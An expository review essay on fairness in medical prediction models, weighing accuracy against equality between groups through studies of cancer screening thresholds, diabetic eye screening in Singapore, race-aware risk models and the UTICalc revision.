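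The gains are uncertain for the groups the methods are meant to help. If a classifier finds 80% of 60 cancers, the 95% confidence interval is about 10 points either way, wider than most of the improvements reported. Repeated images of the same patient add to the uncertainty. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled their patients' recorded race so that any difference between groups had to be due to chance. A test that treated each image as independent still found a "significant" difference in false positive rates 52% of the time, compared with the expected 5% for a test that accounted for repeated images.

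Choosing settings on the test data can also make a method look better than it is. In *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026) trained 960 models for skin cancer and glaucoma. They reasoned that two groups can have the same average score because differences in the features behind it cancel out. They added a second penalty on those differences and reported that it reduced the gap in error rates by 9% to 39% compared with an ordinary penalty, while balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) changed by no more than 0.4 points.

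To get these figures, Özbulak and colleagues searched the test results for the setting and threshold with the smallest gap. They tried 25 combinations of settings for the new method and 5 for the ordinary penalty, so the new method had more chances of producing a small gap by luck. They describe this analysis as showing what each method could attain, but a hospital would have to choose the setting before seeing the results and might not get the same reduction. In their main analysis, they fixed the threshold in advance and found smaller gains, of 1% to 11% on a combined measure of accuracy and fairness, but they again kept only the combinations that did best on the test data.

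## Should accuracy or fairness come first?

People disagree about whether a gap in performance between groups is by itself a reason to change a model, and about how much one group should give up so that another can gain. Hardly anyone defends neglecting a small group to improve average performance, or closing a gap only by missing more disease.

### The case for accuracy

In January 2025, Sabuncu, Wang and Nguyen argued in the journal NEJM AI for "a focus on accuracy, not fairness" in medical diagnostics. They argue that a diagnostic model should be as accurate as possible within each subgroup of patients, even if it then works better for some groups than for others. They think developers should use any information that improves the prediction, including sensitive attributes such as race, and that fairness between groups matters when a decision shares out something scarce.

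In the invented breast screening example, this means using model A for group 1 and model B for group 2. The remaining 12-point gap is a reason to look for a better model for group 2, but it doesn't justify using a worse one for group 1.

The exception for scarce resources makes sense because a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing away from another, whereas giving one patient an intensive care bed means another can't have it. *MEDFAIR* makes a similar distinction, treating the allocation of intensive care beds as a zero-sum problem where parity between groups is important.

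Even so, a developer who follows the accuracy rule has to divide a limited budget. A company that can afford to collect 10,000 more mammograms has to decide which patients to collect them from. Maximising accuracy in every group doesn't settle which group comes first, and a company that counts the extra cancers found will usually choose the larger group.

### Tan and Benos's objections

Tan and Benos (2025) replied to Sabuncu and colleagues in *Addressing Intersectionality, Explainability, and Ethics in AI-Driven Diagnostics*. They agree that accuracy is essential but object that the proposal never defines its subgroups. Race is a social category without a consistent genetic basis, and labels such as "Asian" and "Black" cover very different people.

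The objection that calibration depends on how groups are defined is sound. Among women who have never smoked, lung cancer risk varies so widely between Asian American groups that a model could be perfectly calibrated for "Asian" women as a whole and still misestimate the risk for most of them. But equal sensitivity, or a minimum sensitivity for each group, also requires defining the groups, so the objection doesn't favour fairness over accuracy.

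Tan and Benos also argue that disadvantages compound when they overlap, so a model tuned separately for women and for Black patients may still fail low-income Black women. The chest X-ray networks that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested often missed more disease in patients who belonged to two underserved groups. Sabuncu and colleagues suggest using finer groups, but these contain fewer patients. Five ethnic groups, four age bands and two income levels make 40 combinations. A test set with 1,000 cancers would average 25 in each, far too few for a reliable comparison.

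Tan and Benos cite Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a health-cost algorithm as evidence that ignoring overlapping identities harms patients. But the study found a different fault in the algorithm, its use of cost as a measure of illness. This fault is a stronger objection to putting accuracy first than theirs, because a developer could maximise accuracy in every subgroup and still reproduce the error in the labels.

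Tan and Benos object on privacy grounds that records containing race and other sensitive details make it easier to identify patients and discriminate against them, and that few patients understand what they have consented to. These are real problems, but a hospital needs the same records to check for unequal error rates. Tan and Benos recommend techniques such as federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' data.

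Tan and Benos also warn that unequal tools damage trust in health care, especially among people it has treated badly before. If that kept people away from screening, it could outweigh a gain in accuracy, since the number of cancers found depends as much on attendance as on sensitivity. They do not estimate how large the effect is.

Some of their other proposals are compatible with putting accuracy first. They want models to use more information, including diet, pollution and income. They also propose explainable models and cooperation with social scientists, which are compatible with either priority. They call for a balance between accuracy and fairness but don't say how much accuracy to give up, or for what gain, so their reply is mainly a list of difficulties in carrying out the accuracy-first proposal.

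### Does the argument cover screening?

Sabuncu and colleagues distinguish screening from diagnosis. A patient with a lump wants the most accurate answer about whether it is cancer. A screening programme invites healthy people and must also decide how many to recall, with limited numbers of radiologists, scanners and appointments.

Their argument still applies to part of screening. A model that scores mammograms supplies information, and making its scores more accurate for one woman doesn't make them less accurate for another. The threshold is different because it determines who gets the follow-up appointments. When England introduced a stool test for bowel cancer screening in 2019, the national screening committee chose the threshold partly based on how many colonoscopies hospitals could perform. Fairness should count in such a decision under the rule that Sabuncu and colleagues themselves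 propose.

Diagnosis can involve the same scarcity. If a hospital has a long queue for biopsies, a model that determines which patients with symptoms go first also allocates appointments. So the distinction depends less on symptoms than on whether flagging one patient delays another.

### The case against levelling down

Researchers who design fairness methods mostly measure fairness as the size of a gap between groups, and minimising that gap amounts to treating equality as the only thing of value. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticise this approach, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default" because few of the researchers chose that philosophy or would defend it.

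To show how easily this happens, they ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. Both toolkits narrowed the gap between groups partly by raising rates for the disadvantaged group and partly by lowering them for the advantaged one. Fairness reports usually give only the size of the gap, so a developer who followed the instructions would not have noticed that the advantaged group's rates had fallen.

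A strict egalitarian holds that inequality is bad in itself, even when removing it helps nobody. Critics give the example of a lifeboat that will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard. If equality were all that mattered, it would be better for all three to drown. Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion by valuing welfare as well as equality. Other philosophers drop equality and either give extra weight to benefits for the worst off (prioritarianism) or aim to bring everyone to an adequate level (sufficientarianism). None of these last three views supports missing cancers in group 1 when group 2 gains nothing.

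Strict equality has defenders. Kuppler and others, quoted by Mittelstadt and colleagues, see no obvious reason why some people should face a higher chance of error than others. Patients in a worse-served group can fairly complain that they did nothing to deserve their higher risk, but missing cancers in other patients to equalize error rates doesn't resolve that complaint.

A US desegregation case shows the danger of this kind of equality. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and in 1971 the Supreme Court allowed the closure. Black residents received equal treatment but still had no public pool to swim in. The comparison with software is imperfect, because the city acted out of contempt and a developer who minimises a gap usually means well, but in both cases the people who complained get nothing they wanted.

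Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified, because it can remove an unfair advantage in a competition for limited places. They think this rarely applies to cancer detection, because finding cancer in men doesn't prevent anyone from finding it in women. That is true of a model's scores but less true of a programme with too few colonoscopies, as the bowel cancer threshold shows.

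Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could hold back a model that works well only for the majority. Since the majority is often the biggest market, this would put commercial pressure on the developer to improve the model for everyone. In the meantime, patients in the majority would be diagnosed later. Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that many uses of fairness software are part of any such plan.

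### A minimum for every group

In place of equality, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints. For sensitivity, the rule is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = g) ≥ k, for every group g

where k is the lowest acceptable sensitivity. Making the better-served group worse off does nothing to satisfy this rule, so software that follows it has no reason to level down. The developer adjusts the threshold separately for each group, tries many combinations, and keeps those that no other combination beats on both accuracy and the minimum.

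Mittelstadt and colleagues tested the idea on census data, with a model that predicts who has a high income. As they raised the minimum share of people the model had to select, the share of women selected rose to match the share of men, without any loss for men, and then both rose together. But at the same gap between men and women, the resulting model was usually less accurate than one trained with an equality constraint, because it could not reduce the gap by relabelling uncertain cases in the better-served group. The demonstration used training data and involved no patients.

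The rule's outcome depends heavily on k. In the invented example, a minimum of 70% permits models A, B and C, so a developer who picks the most accurate model would release A and keep the 20-point gap. A minimum of 75% leaves only B among the single models. A minimum of 80% excludes all three models and the combination of A for group 1 and B for group 2, so the developer would have to lower a threshold or collect better data.

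A screening programme also needs a limit on false alarms, because flagging everybody would meet any minimum. Mittelstadt and colleagues don't offer a general value for k. They want the people responsible for each use to debate what level of harm is acceptable, and they see the need for that debate as an advantage. One natural starting point is the care patients already receive, since a new model that finds less disease in some group than doctors do now would be hard to defend.

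### No group may lose

Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Sum Fairness*, build their whole standard on such a comparison. They work for Lunit, a medical imaging company in Seoul. In the strict version of their rule, a developer may replace an existing model with a new one if overall performance does not fall and

min over g of (new performance in g − old performance in g) ≥ 0

The gap between groups may grow, provided that no group does worse than before.

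Researchers tested four versions of a network on chest X-rays from Boston, with patients in five racial groups. One version received the patient's race as an extra input, a practice that raises questions of its own. For lung lesions, this version had a higher AUROC than the standard network in every group, but the gap between groups was wider. Another version, trained to ignore any trace of race in the image, narrowed the gap but did worse in at least one group. By an ordinary fairness measure, the version trained to ignore race would be the better choice, even though the version given race had a higher AUROC for at least one group.

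The test is a useful illustration but weak evidence about these particular networks. The test set had 3,403 images, and a racial group needed only five positive and five negative cases to be included. In a group that small, a slight gain or loss could easily be due to chance. Results for the other three findings, including pneumonia, were less clear.

Because the rule compares each model with the previous one, the order of release matters. A developer that starts with model C, which finds 70% of cancers in both groups, may replace it with A, since group 1 gains 160 detected cancers and group 2 loses none. It may not then replace A with B, because group 1 would lose 80, even though it could have moved directly from C to B, with gains for both groups. If the first model worked less well for one group, the rule protects the other groups' advantage. Belhadj and colleagues acknowledge that the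 rule needs a baseline and may favour larger groups, and they recommend using it alongside other measures.

Preference-based fairness avoids some of this dependence on history. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness Without Harm* defines it to mean that each group should get the highest accuracy and prefer its own predictions to the other available sets. If A and B both exist, women in group 2 would choose B, so a developer who gives everyone A fails the test whichever model came first. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* pursues this by training separate components for different groups and using them only where they pass a no-harm check. These approaches suit diagnosis well but are harder to apply where groups compete for follow-up appointments, because the best threshold for one group can leave fewer appointments for another.

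### Bowel cancer: one threshold or two?

Bowel cancer screening is a real test of levelling up. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) measures the concentration of blood in a stool sample, and screening programmes offer people above a threshold a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. FIT doesn't use AI, but like a classifier, it gives each person a score and needs a threshold. Several national programmes have found that it misses a larger share of cancers in women than in men.

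Part of the reason is that women's cancers produce lower scores. *Interval cancer after two rounds of a Swedish population-based screening program* (Ribbing Wilén and Blom, 2023) covers 552 people diagnosed with bowel cancer within a year of the test. The median score was 153 micrograms of blood per gram of stool (µg/g) in women and 265 in men. Tumours in the upper part of the bowel, far from the rectum, had much lower scores in both sexes, and a larger share of the women's cancers were there.

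England introduced FIT with a threshold of 120 µg/g for everyone, while the Swedish region of Stockholm–Gotland has used 40 µg/g for women and 80 µg/g for men since 2015. Ribbing Wilén, Saraste and Blom (2022), in *Interval cancers in a population-based screening program for colorectal cancer*, followed the first round, in which 146,978 people aged 60 to 69 took the test. They also estimated the results if the region had used 80 µg/g for both sexes. The table combines their two age groups.

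| | Women, threshold 40 | Women, threshold 80 (estimate) | Men, threshold 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 1,944 | 1,100 | 1,577 |
| Cancers found by screening | 122 | 93 | 135 |
| Cancers after a negative test, within two years | 41 | 74 | 83 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 56% | 62% |
| Interval cancers per 10,000 people with a negative screen | 6.0 | 9.8 | 12.6 |

The lower threshold for women found 29 more cancers and required 844 more colonoscopies, which raised the region's total by nearly a third. Each additional cancer took about 29 colonoscopies to find, compared with 12 both in women above 80 µg/g and in men. Some of the extra colonoscopies will also have found growths that might later become cancer. The procedure is fairly safe. In a large randomised trial, about 12,000 people had a screening colonoscopy, and none had a perforated bowel or died from the screening within 30 days.

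The single-threshold estimate probably understates FIT's sensitivity in women. Ribbing Wilén and colleagues assumed that every cancer found in a woman with a score between 40 and 79 would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Men with the same scores had no colonoscopy, so the data include only those of their cancers that were in fact diagnosed in that time. If half of the 29 additional cancers in women had remained undiagnosed for those two years, women's sensitivity at a threshold of 80 would have been 61%, about the same as men's. The study is therefore poor evidence of how unequal a single threshold would be, though it is good evidence that a lower threshold finds more cancers in women.

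After two rounds of screening, the thresholds for women and men looked well matched. Sensitivity was 68% in women and 64% in men, a difference that could be due to chance. Men still had more interval cancers, 10.9 per 10,000 negative screens compared with 6.7 in women, because bowel cancer is more common in men. As a share of the cancers expected without screening, interval cancers were nearly equal, at 34% in women and 36% in men. Ribbing Wilén and Blom conclude that the results support separate thresholds.

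They also estimated that a threshold of 80 for everyone would have given men and women similar rates of interval cancer per person, but a significantly lower sensitivity in women. Each policy therefore equalises only one of the two measures. Equal sensitivity means that the test is as likely to detect cancer in women who have it as in men who have it, while equal interval cancer rates mean that men and women who have just had a negative result have the same risk of a cancer diagnosis in the next two years. Equal sensitivity seems the better standard for judging the test, because interval cancer rates partly reflect how common the disease is.

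Compared with a single threshold of 80, Sweden's policy satisfies positive-sum fairness as long as the extra colonoscopies don't delay men's. It also raises the minimum sensitivity without lowering men's. Whether it satisfies accuracy-first depends on the cancer risk in men with scores between 40 and 79, which the region could not measure. About 3.4% of the extra colonoscopies in women found cancer. If the risk in those men is higher, a programme with a fixed number of colonoscopies would find more cancers by examining some of them instead. After the first round, Ribbing Wilén and colleagues suggested that the men's threshold might need to come down. Closing the estimated gap at a single threshold of 80 by levelling down would have meant raising the men's threshold until their sensitivity fell from 62% to 56%. This would have required fewer colonoscopies but missed more cancers in men, and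 it would have helped no women unless hospitals had given them the freed appointments.

### Eye screening in Singapore

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and early treatment can prevent blindness. Researchers in Singapore built a deep learning system that detects it in photographs of the eye. The system found 100% of the cases that needed a specialist in Chinese patients, 99.3% in Indian patients and 97.1% in Malay patients. In *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World*, Muyskens, Ballantyne and colleagues (2024) ask whether a health service may use such a tool if every group benefits but Malay patients benefit least.

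Malay patients make up at least 20% of Singaporeans with diabetes and tend to have poorer control of the disease, yet they account for only 7.3% of patients referred to a specialist. The ethical question depends partly on the cause of this disparity. Human graders are unlikely to be overlooking disease in Malay patients, because they look at anonymous images. If they were, replacing them with the tool would shrink the disparity considerably. If the cause is instead that fewer Malay patients attend screening, for instance because they can't afford time off work, the tool leaves that cause in place and adds a small inequality of its own. Muyskens and colleagues calculate that the Malay share of referrals would then fall from 7.3% to 7.1%.

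Muyskens and colleagues conclude that the health service may use the tool anyway. Human graders' sensitivity can be as low as 90%. Compared with graders at that level, the tool would find about 7 more cases for every 100 Malay patients with the disease who attend screening. Refusing to use it would keep the gap smaller by denying everyone this benefit, including Malay patients. They would find the tool much harder to justify if Malay patients gained nothing, though they think compensation might sometimes be enough.

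The principle is persuasive because the alternative is a form of levelling down, but the numbers don't show that every group would gain. Muyskens and colleagues also describe the tool and human graders as having roughly equal sensitivity. If graders find 98% of cases in Malay patients, the tool would make Malay patients worse off while helping Chinese patients.

How the clinic uses the tool also matters. Its designers intended it to examine the images first and pass a selection to human graders. If the graders see only those images, the two steps together cannot find more disease than the weaker step alone. With graders at 90%, the combined process would find 87% to 90% of cases in Malay patients and 90% in Chinese patients, so no group would gain sensitivity and Malay patients might lose a little. To get the full 7 points, the clinic would have to refer patients on the tool's result alone.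 It would then wrongly refer 18% of Malay, 27% of Indian and 24% of Chinese patients who are healthy, compared with about 1% under human graders.

The stronger argument for the tool is that it makes screening cheaper and faster, so the service can screen more people. Malay patients would benefit from this only if they attended, so Muyskens and colleagues recommend introducing the tool alongside efforts to make screening more accessible and culturally acceptable to them.

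They also consider whether using a tool that works less well for a minority shows disrespect. They doubt it, and point out that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are also less accurate on darker skin. But Mittelstadt and colleagues cite the same devices as an example of harm, because they overestimated oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, which delayed treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

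### Releasing a model for some patients only

In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (2024), Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu, who also co-wrote the Singapore analysis, argue that a health service may use a model for the groups it serves well and keep other patients on existing care until better data are available. Releasing the model to everyone could harm the groups missing from its training data, while withholding it would deny everyone else the benefit.

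Suppose radiologists working alone find 75% of cancers in both groups of the invented population, with the same false positive rate as model A. They would find 750 cancers. Using A for everyone would find 860, but 10 fewer in group 2 than radiologists alone. Using A only for group 1 would find 870, with no fewer found in either group. On these numbers, selective deployment is better than releasing A to everyone, and withholding A would miss 120 more cancers in group 1.

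The obvious objection is that a health service would be choosing to create a 15-point gap, often in favour of people who already have better health care. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that excluding people from a benefit can express unequal concern for them and deepen stigma, even when it does them no material harm. Being told that a new cancer test is "not for you" could also discourage people from attending screening. Clinics would have to ask all patients which group they belong to, and would need a rule for those of mixed background.

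Selective deployment may also become permanent. A company that can sell its model for use in the majority has less reason to pay for data on anyone else, and a clinic that never runs the model on excluded patients will not learn how it performs for them. Regulators could set a deadline or require the company to collect the missing data as a condition of sale. Clinics could also run the model on excluded patients' images without letting it affect their care, as Kelly and colleagues did in London.

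Before excluding a group, a developer should check whether a different threshold or model would serve it better. In the example, model B finds 156 of the cancers in group 2, six more than radiologists find alone. Exclusion is justified only if every available version does worse for the group than its existing care, after counting false alarms. In Singapore, that again depends on how much disease human graders find in Malay patients. If the graders find 98%, Malay patients are better off with them, but if they find 90%, some Malay patients could lose their sight by being excluded from a tool that finds 97%.

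## Should race be an input to a cancer risk model?

A programme that uses a separate threshold or model for each group, as Swedish bowel screening does for women and men, has to know which group each patient belongs to. When the groups are racial, many doctors and researchers object to asking patients for this information. A race-blind model always gives two patients with the same recorded risk factors the same score, while a race-aware model can give them different scores if their race differs. Leaving race out is meant to protect some patients, but it can make predictions worse for them. Including it can correct the predictions, but it also makes a crude social category part of a medical decision.

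### What race adds to a score

Suppose that women with the same age, breast density and family history have a 1% risk of cancer in group 1 and a 2% risk in group 2. A race-blind model cannot tell them apart. At best, it gives them all the average risk, weighted by the size of each group:

Pr(Y = 1 | x) = Σ Pr(A = g | x) × Pr(Y = 1 | x, A = g), summed over the groups g

Here x stands for the recorded risk factors. If four in five women with the same x belong to group 1, the model gives women in both groups a risk of 1.2%. At a threshold of 1.7% it flags none of them, although the risk for women in group 2 is above the threshold. A race-blind score therefore mostly reflects the risk of the largest group.

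Adding race as a single term moves all the scores in a group up or down together, so it mainly improves calibration and hardly affects the group's AUROC.

### Breast cancer

In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in 931,186 American women. Their model estimates the six-year risk of advanced breast cancer to help decide who needs yearly mammograms or extra imaging. Black women in the study had advanced cancer about twice as often as white women.

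When the researchers refitted the model without race, it predicted only 61 advanced cancers for every 100 that occurred in Black women screened annually, but 128 for every 100 in Asian women. With race included, predictions matched the totals in every group, partly because a model with a separate term for each group automatically matches that group's total in the data used to fit it.

Dropping race also changed who would be offered more screening. Among Black women, the share of advanced cancers that occurred in those rated at intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% to 47.5%. Among Asian women, it rose from 6.1% to 16.7%.

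The race-aware model found more of Black women's cancers by putting far more Black women in the higher risk categories, 58.5% compared with 24.1% without race. It was no better at distinguishing the Black women who would develop advanced cancer from those who would not, with an AUROC of 0.653 compared with 0.656 without race. But the percentages imply that the additional women in the higher categories had roughly four-fifths of the average risk for Black women, which is still well above the average for white women.

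### Bowel cancer

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) found less clear results in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*. They studied 4,230 patients in a Californian health system who had surgery for bowel cancer, and predicted whose cancer would return within three years. Because missing a recurrence is much worse than an unnecessary test, they set the threshold for flagging a patient for closer follow-up at a 5% risk.

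They compared a race-blind model with three race-aware ones. The table shows the effect of the simplest race-aware model, which adds race and lets its influence vary with cancer stage. The table gives net benefit as a percentage of the highest possible value.

| Group | Recurrence within 3 years | False negative rate, without → with race | False positive rate, without → with race | Net benefit, without → with race |
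|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7 → 60.4 |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5 → 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2 → 66.2 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7 → 67.5 |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer by several measures, and calibration for Black patients improved markedly. But the model with race missed about as many recurrences overall as the model without it (7.3% compared with 7.2%). Judging by the size of the groups, it missed about ten more among white patients and about ten fewer among all other patients.

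Net benefit fell for Black patients because the model flagged about one more recurrence among them but raised nearly 50 more false alarms, and a 5% threshold implies accepting only 19 false alarms per recurrence. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have had a higher net benefit (67.5) than either model. These differences are based on few patients. The fall in the false negative rate for Asian patients from 10.0% to 1.6% amounts to about five people.

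The two more elaborate models, one of which fitted each racial group separately, had a lower overall AUROC, 0.73 instead of 0.75. According to Khor and colleagues, these models did not improve fairness further because the groups were small.

Race can also help a model allow for poor records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examined family history of bowel cancer in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants developed the disease slightly more often than white participants, but were less likely to report a relative who had it and more likely not to know their family history. The absence of a recorded family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient than for a white patient.

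A reported family history raised the odds of bowel cancer within ten years by about 80% among white participants but made almost no difference among Black participants. A race-blind model has to use one figure for everyone, in this case 26%. It underestimated risk in Black participants and overestimated it in white participants. Adding race, and letting the effect of family history differ by race, corrected much of this error. Black participants then made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. AUROC was low for both models and barely changed, rising from 0.606 to 0.613.

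The correction has a drawback for some Black patients. Compared with a white patient who reports no family history, the race-aware model gives these odds of cancer:

| | No family history reported | Family history reported |
|---|---|---|
| White patient | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Black patient | 1.38 | 1.40 |

If a Black patient knows for certain that a parent had bowel cancer, the race-adjusted model still gives that information almost no weight, because other Black patients' family history records are unreliable. Collecting better family histories would fix the cause. Zink and colleagues also call for better data, and present the adjustment as a way to cope with existing records.

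Race does not always improve a model. In *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, a study of bowel cancers and advanced precancerous growths, the procedure for choosing predictors left race out. When the researchers added it anyway, the odds for African Americans were 1.08 times those for European Americans, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.54.

### Lung cancer and life expectancy

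Race is not among the five most common inputs to lung screening models, according to the systematic review *Use and impact of risk-based eligibility models in low-dose computed tomography* (2026). Age and smoking habits are the most common. Eligibility criteria that don't use race can still produce large racial differences. *Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities* reports that, under the US Task Force's race-blind criteria, the number of people eligible for each lung cancer that occurs is 53% lower among African Americans than among white Americans.

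Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, studied a model called LYFS-CT, which estimates how many days of life a person would gain from three yearly scans. People qualify for screening if the estimate is at least 16.2 days. The model combines the risk of dying of lung cancer with general life expectancy, and uses race to calculate both. For African Americans, a higher risk of lung cancer death raises the estimated gain from screening, while a shorter life expectancy lowers it.

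The researchers removed race from both parts of the model and applied the race-blind version to a national survey of 25,601 people aged 50 to 80 who had smoked. African American eligibility fell by 39%, or about 414,000 people nationally, while Hispanic eligibility rose by 108% and Asian eligibility by 73%. By the original model's estimates, the African Americans who lost eligibility would each have gained 18.5 days of life from screening, compared with about 14 days for the Hispanic and Asian people who became eligible. This comparison assumes that the original model's estimates are right. The evidence supports that assumption for African Americans, among whom the original model predicted 103 lung cancer deaths for every 100 that occurred, while the race-blind version predicted only 72.

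Using race to estimate life expectancy raises a different problem. African Americans live shorter lives partly because of worse access to health care, so a model that counts this against them adds to their disadvantage. Landy and colleagues therefore calculate life expectancy twice for each non-white person, once with the person's own race and once as if the person were white, and keep the result more favourable to screening. They still use the person's own race to calculate lung cancer risk. The change makes 138,000 more African Americans eligible, an increase of 13%, and nobody loses eligibility. The newly eligible would gain an average of 15.5 days of life from screening, just under the usual cut-off. The online version of LYFS-CT now uses this method.

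However, including race does not by itself make a model accurate. PLCOm2012 uses race in its standard version, but it gave low risk scores to most African Americans with cancer at one screening centre. *Association of Race With Lung Cancer Risk Among Adults*, which reported this result, notes that African Americans made up 5% or less of the participants in the trials behind such models.

### Judging a model by its benefit to patients

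Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, sort complaints about medical algorithms into four kinds:

- use of race: the model includes race as an input, or leaves it out
- unequal decision rates: the model recommends a test or treatment to a larger share of some groups
- unequal error rates: the model misses more disease, or raises more false alarms, in some groups
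- label bias: the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what matters, such as costs used in place of illness

They argue that none of the first three is enough to show that a model is unfair, and that developers should instead ask how its decisions affect patients. Like Pfohl and colleagues, they favour one risk threshold for everyone, because either raising or lowering it to equalise a statistic harms people.

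They illustrate this with a race-aware lung cancer model and participants in a large American screening trial. The recommended threshold is a risk of 2%.

| Group | Share above 2% | False negative rate at 2% | Threshold for equal screening rates | Threshold for equal false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 74% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| White | 62% | 13% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
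| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Equal screening rates would deny scans to Black participants with a 2.5% risk while offering them to Hispanic participants with a 1.3% risk. Equal false negative rates would have a similar but smaller effect.

In *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups*, Young, Katki and colleagues (2025) applied LYFS-CT to national data and found the same conflict. To make 36% of every group eligible, the minimum gain would have to be 5.2 days for Hispanic people and 12.4 days for African Americans. Someone who could gain eight days would then qualify if they were Hispanic but not if they were African American. But a single cut-off of 16.2 days would save 60% of the life-years that screening could save among African Americans and only 26% among Hispanic people. Young and colleagues present this as a choice policymakers must make openly.

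The argument from benefit is a strong objection to equalising screening rates for their own sake, but it is weaker where the risk estimates are poor. Among Hispanic people, 44% of cancers occurred in those below the screening threshold. If the model underestimated the risk for many of these people, they would have gained from a scan, and the false negative rate is a useful warning of that error.

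### How often race changes the decision

The same reasoning weakens the case for using race. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, used the averaging formula above to make race-blind versions of three recommended race-aware models, then compared the decisions. Net benefit is given per 10,000 people.

| Decision | Same decision with or without race | Net benefit without race | Gain from adding race |
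|---|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| CT screening for lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The race-blind versions were badly calibrated, but most people were too far from the threshold for the error to change their decision. Those whose decision did change were close to the threshold, where benefit and harm balance, so they had little to gain from either choice.

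When treatment is scarce, the threshold is no longer the point where benefit and harm balance. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could have statins, adding race to the model would give Black patients about 80 more units of net benefit per 10,000, on top of 533 without it. The breast cancer categories that Kerlikowske and colleagues used are percentiles of risk, so they aren't based on a balance of benefit and harm either. That may explain why so many Black women changed category.

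A small average loss can also hide a larger loss in one group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues built a model to choose British adults for a diabetes prevention programme. The model improved the Asian group's score by 55 per 10,000 with ethnicity included, but by 23 without it. White people made up 94% of the cohort and gained 7 from the model that included ethnicity, so the difference for the Asian group would barely show in an overall average.

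### UTICalc: a calculator that dropped race

UTICalc helps doctors estimate the risk that a young child with a fever has a urinary tract infection. Children under two cannot give a urine sample on demand, so a doctor has to insert a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The calculator recommends using a catheter when the risk of infection is 2% or more. Its 2018 version used race, along with age, sex and circumcision, how high the fever was, and whether it had another likely cause. In 2022, its developers replaced race with how long the fever had lasted and whether the child had had an infection before. Sensitivity stayed at about 95% and specificity at about 35%.

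In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 292 children. The revision reduced the gap in sensitivity between Black children and others from 44 percentage points to 14. Both figures are imprecise, with standard deviations of 34 and 19 points.

The researchers then built a decision tree. It begins with the choice of whether to use a catheter, continues through the urine test and the choice of whether to give antibiotics, and ends with the infection cured, persisting or absent. Each ending has a utility between 0 and 1. The expected utility of a decision is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its probability:

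EU = Σ Pr(outcome | decision) × utility of outcome

The new version changed the catheter decision for about a quarter of the children. Among the 112 Black children, it added 27 catheterisations and removed 7. Among the 180 other children, it added 8 and removed 35. But average expected utility was almost identical, at 0.9504 before and 0.9499 after, and the difference between the racial groups did not change significantly. Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes.

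More equal sensitivity did not measurably change benefit here, but how the researchers measured benefit matters a great deal. They derived the utilities from medical bills, counting a missed infection as $900 for a second emergency visit and $4 for antibiotics. The tree gives no separate weight to a child's pain or to kidney damage from an untreated infection. The researchers then adjusted the formula so that the tree's options would have equal utility at a risk of 2%, which builds the calculator's own threshold into the measure of benefit.

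The outcomes are also predicted rather than observed. Each version of UTICalc supplies the probabilities used to judge it, so a version that underestimates Black children's risk will also underestimate the harm of leaving them untested. By this measure, Black children had slightly higher expected utility than others even under the old version, which missed more of their infections. Recalibrating the predictions made little difference to average utility. The study shows that sensitivity and benefit can diverge, but it is weak evidence that Black children gained nothing from the change.

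### Race as a stand-in for other causes

*Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes race as a social category, not a genetic one, as do Tan and Benos. If race predicts disease, another factor usually explains why, and a model could use that factor instead. UTICalc supports this view, since two clinical questions replaced race with no loss of overall sensitivity.

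Similarly, older equations for kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test results. Were and colleagues say that these estimates were too high and delayed specialist care. Coots and colleagues reply in their review that the adjustment kept the estimates accurate, and that simply removing it made Black patients look sicker than they were. Researchers later found a better solution, which was to replace race with cystatin C, a protein measured in the blood. This kept the estimates approximately right for both groups.

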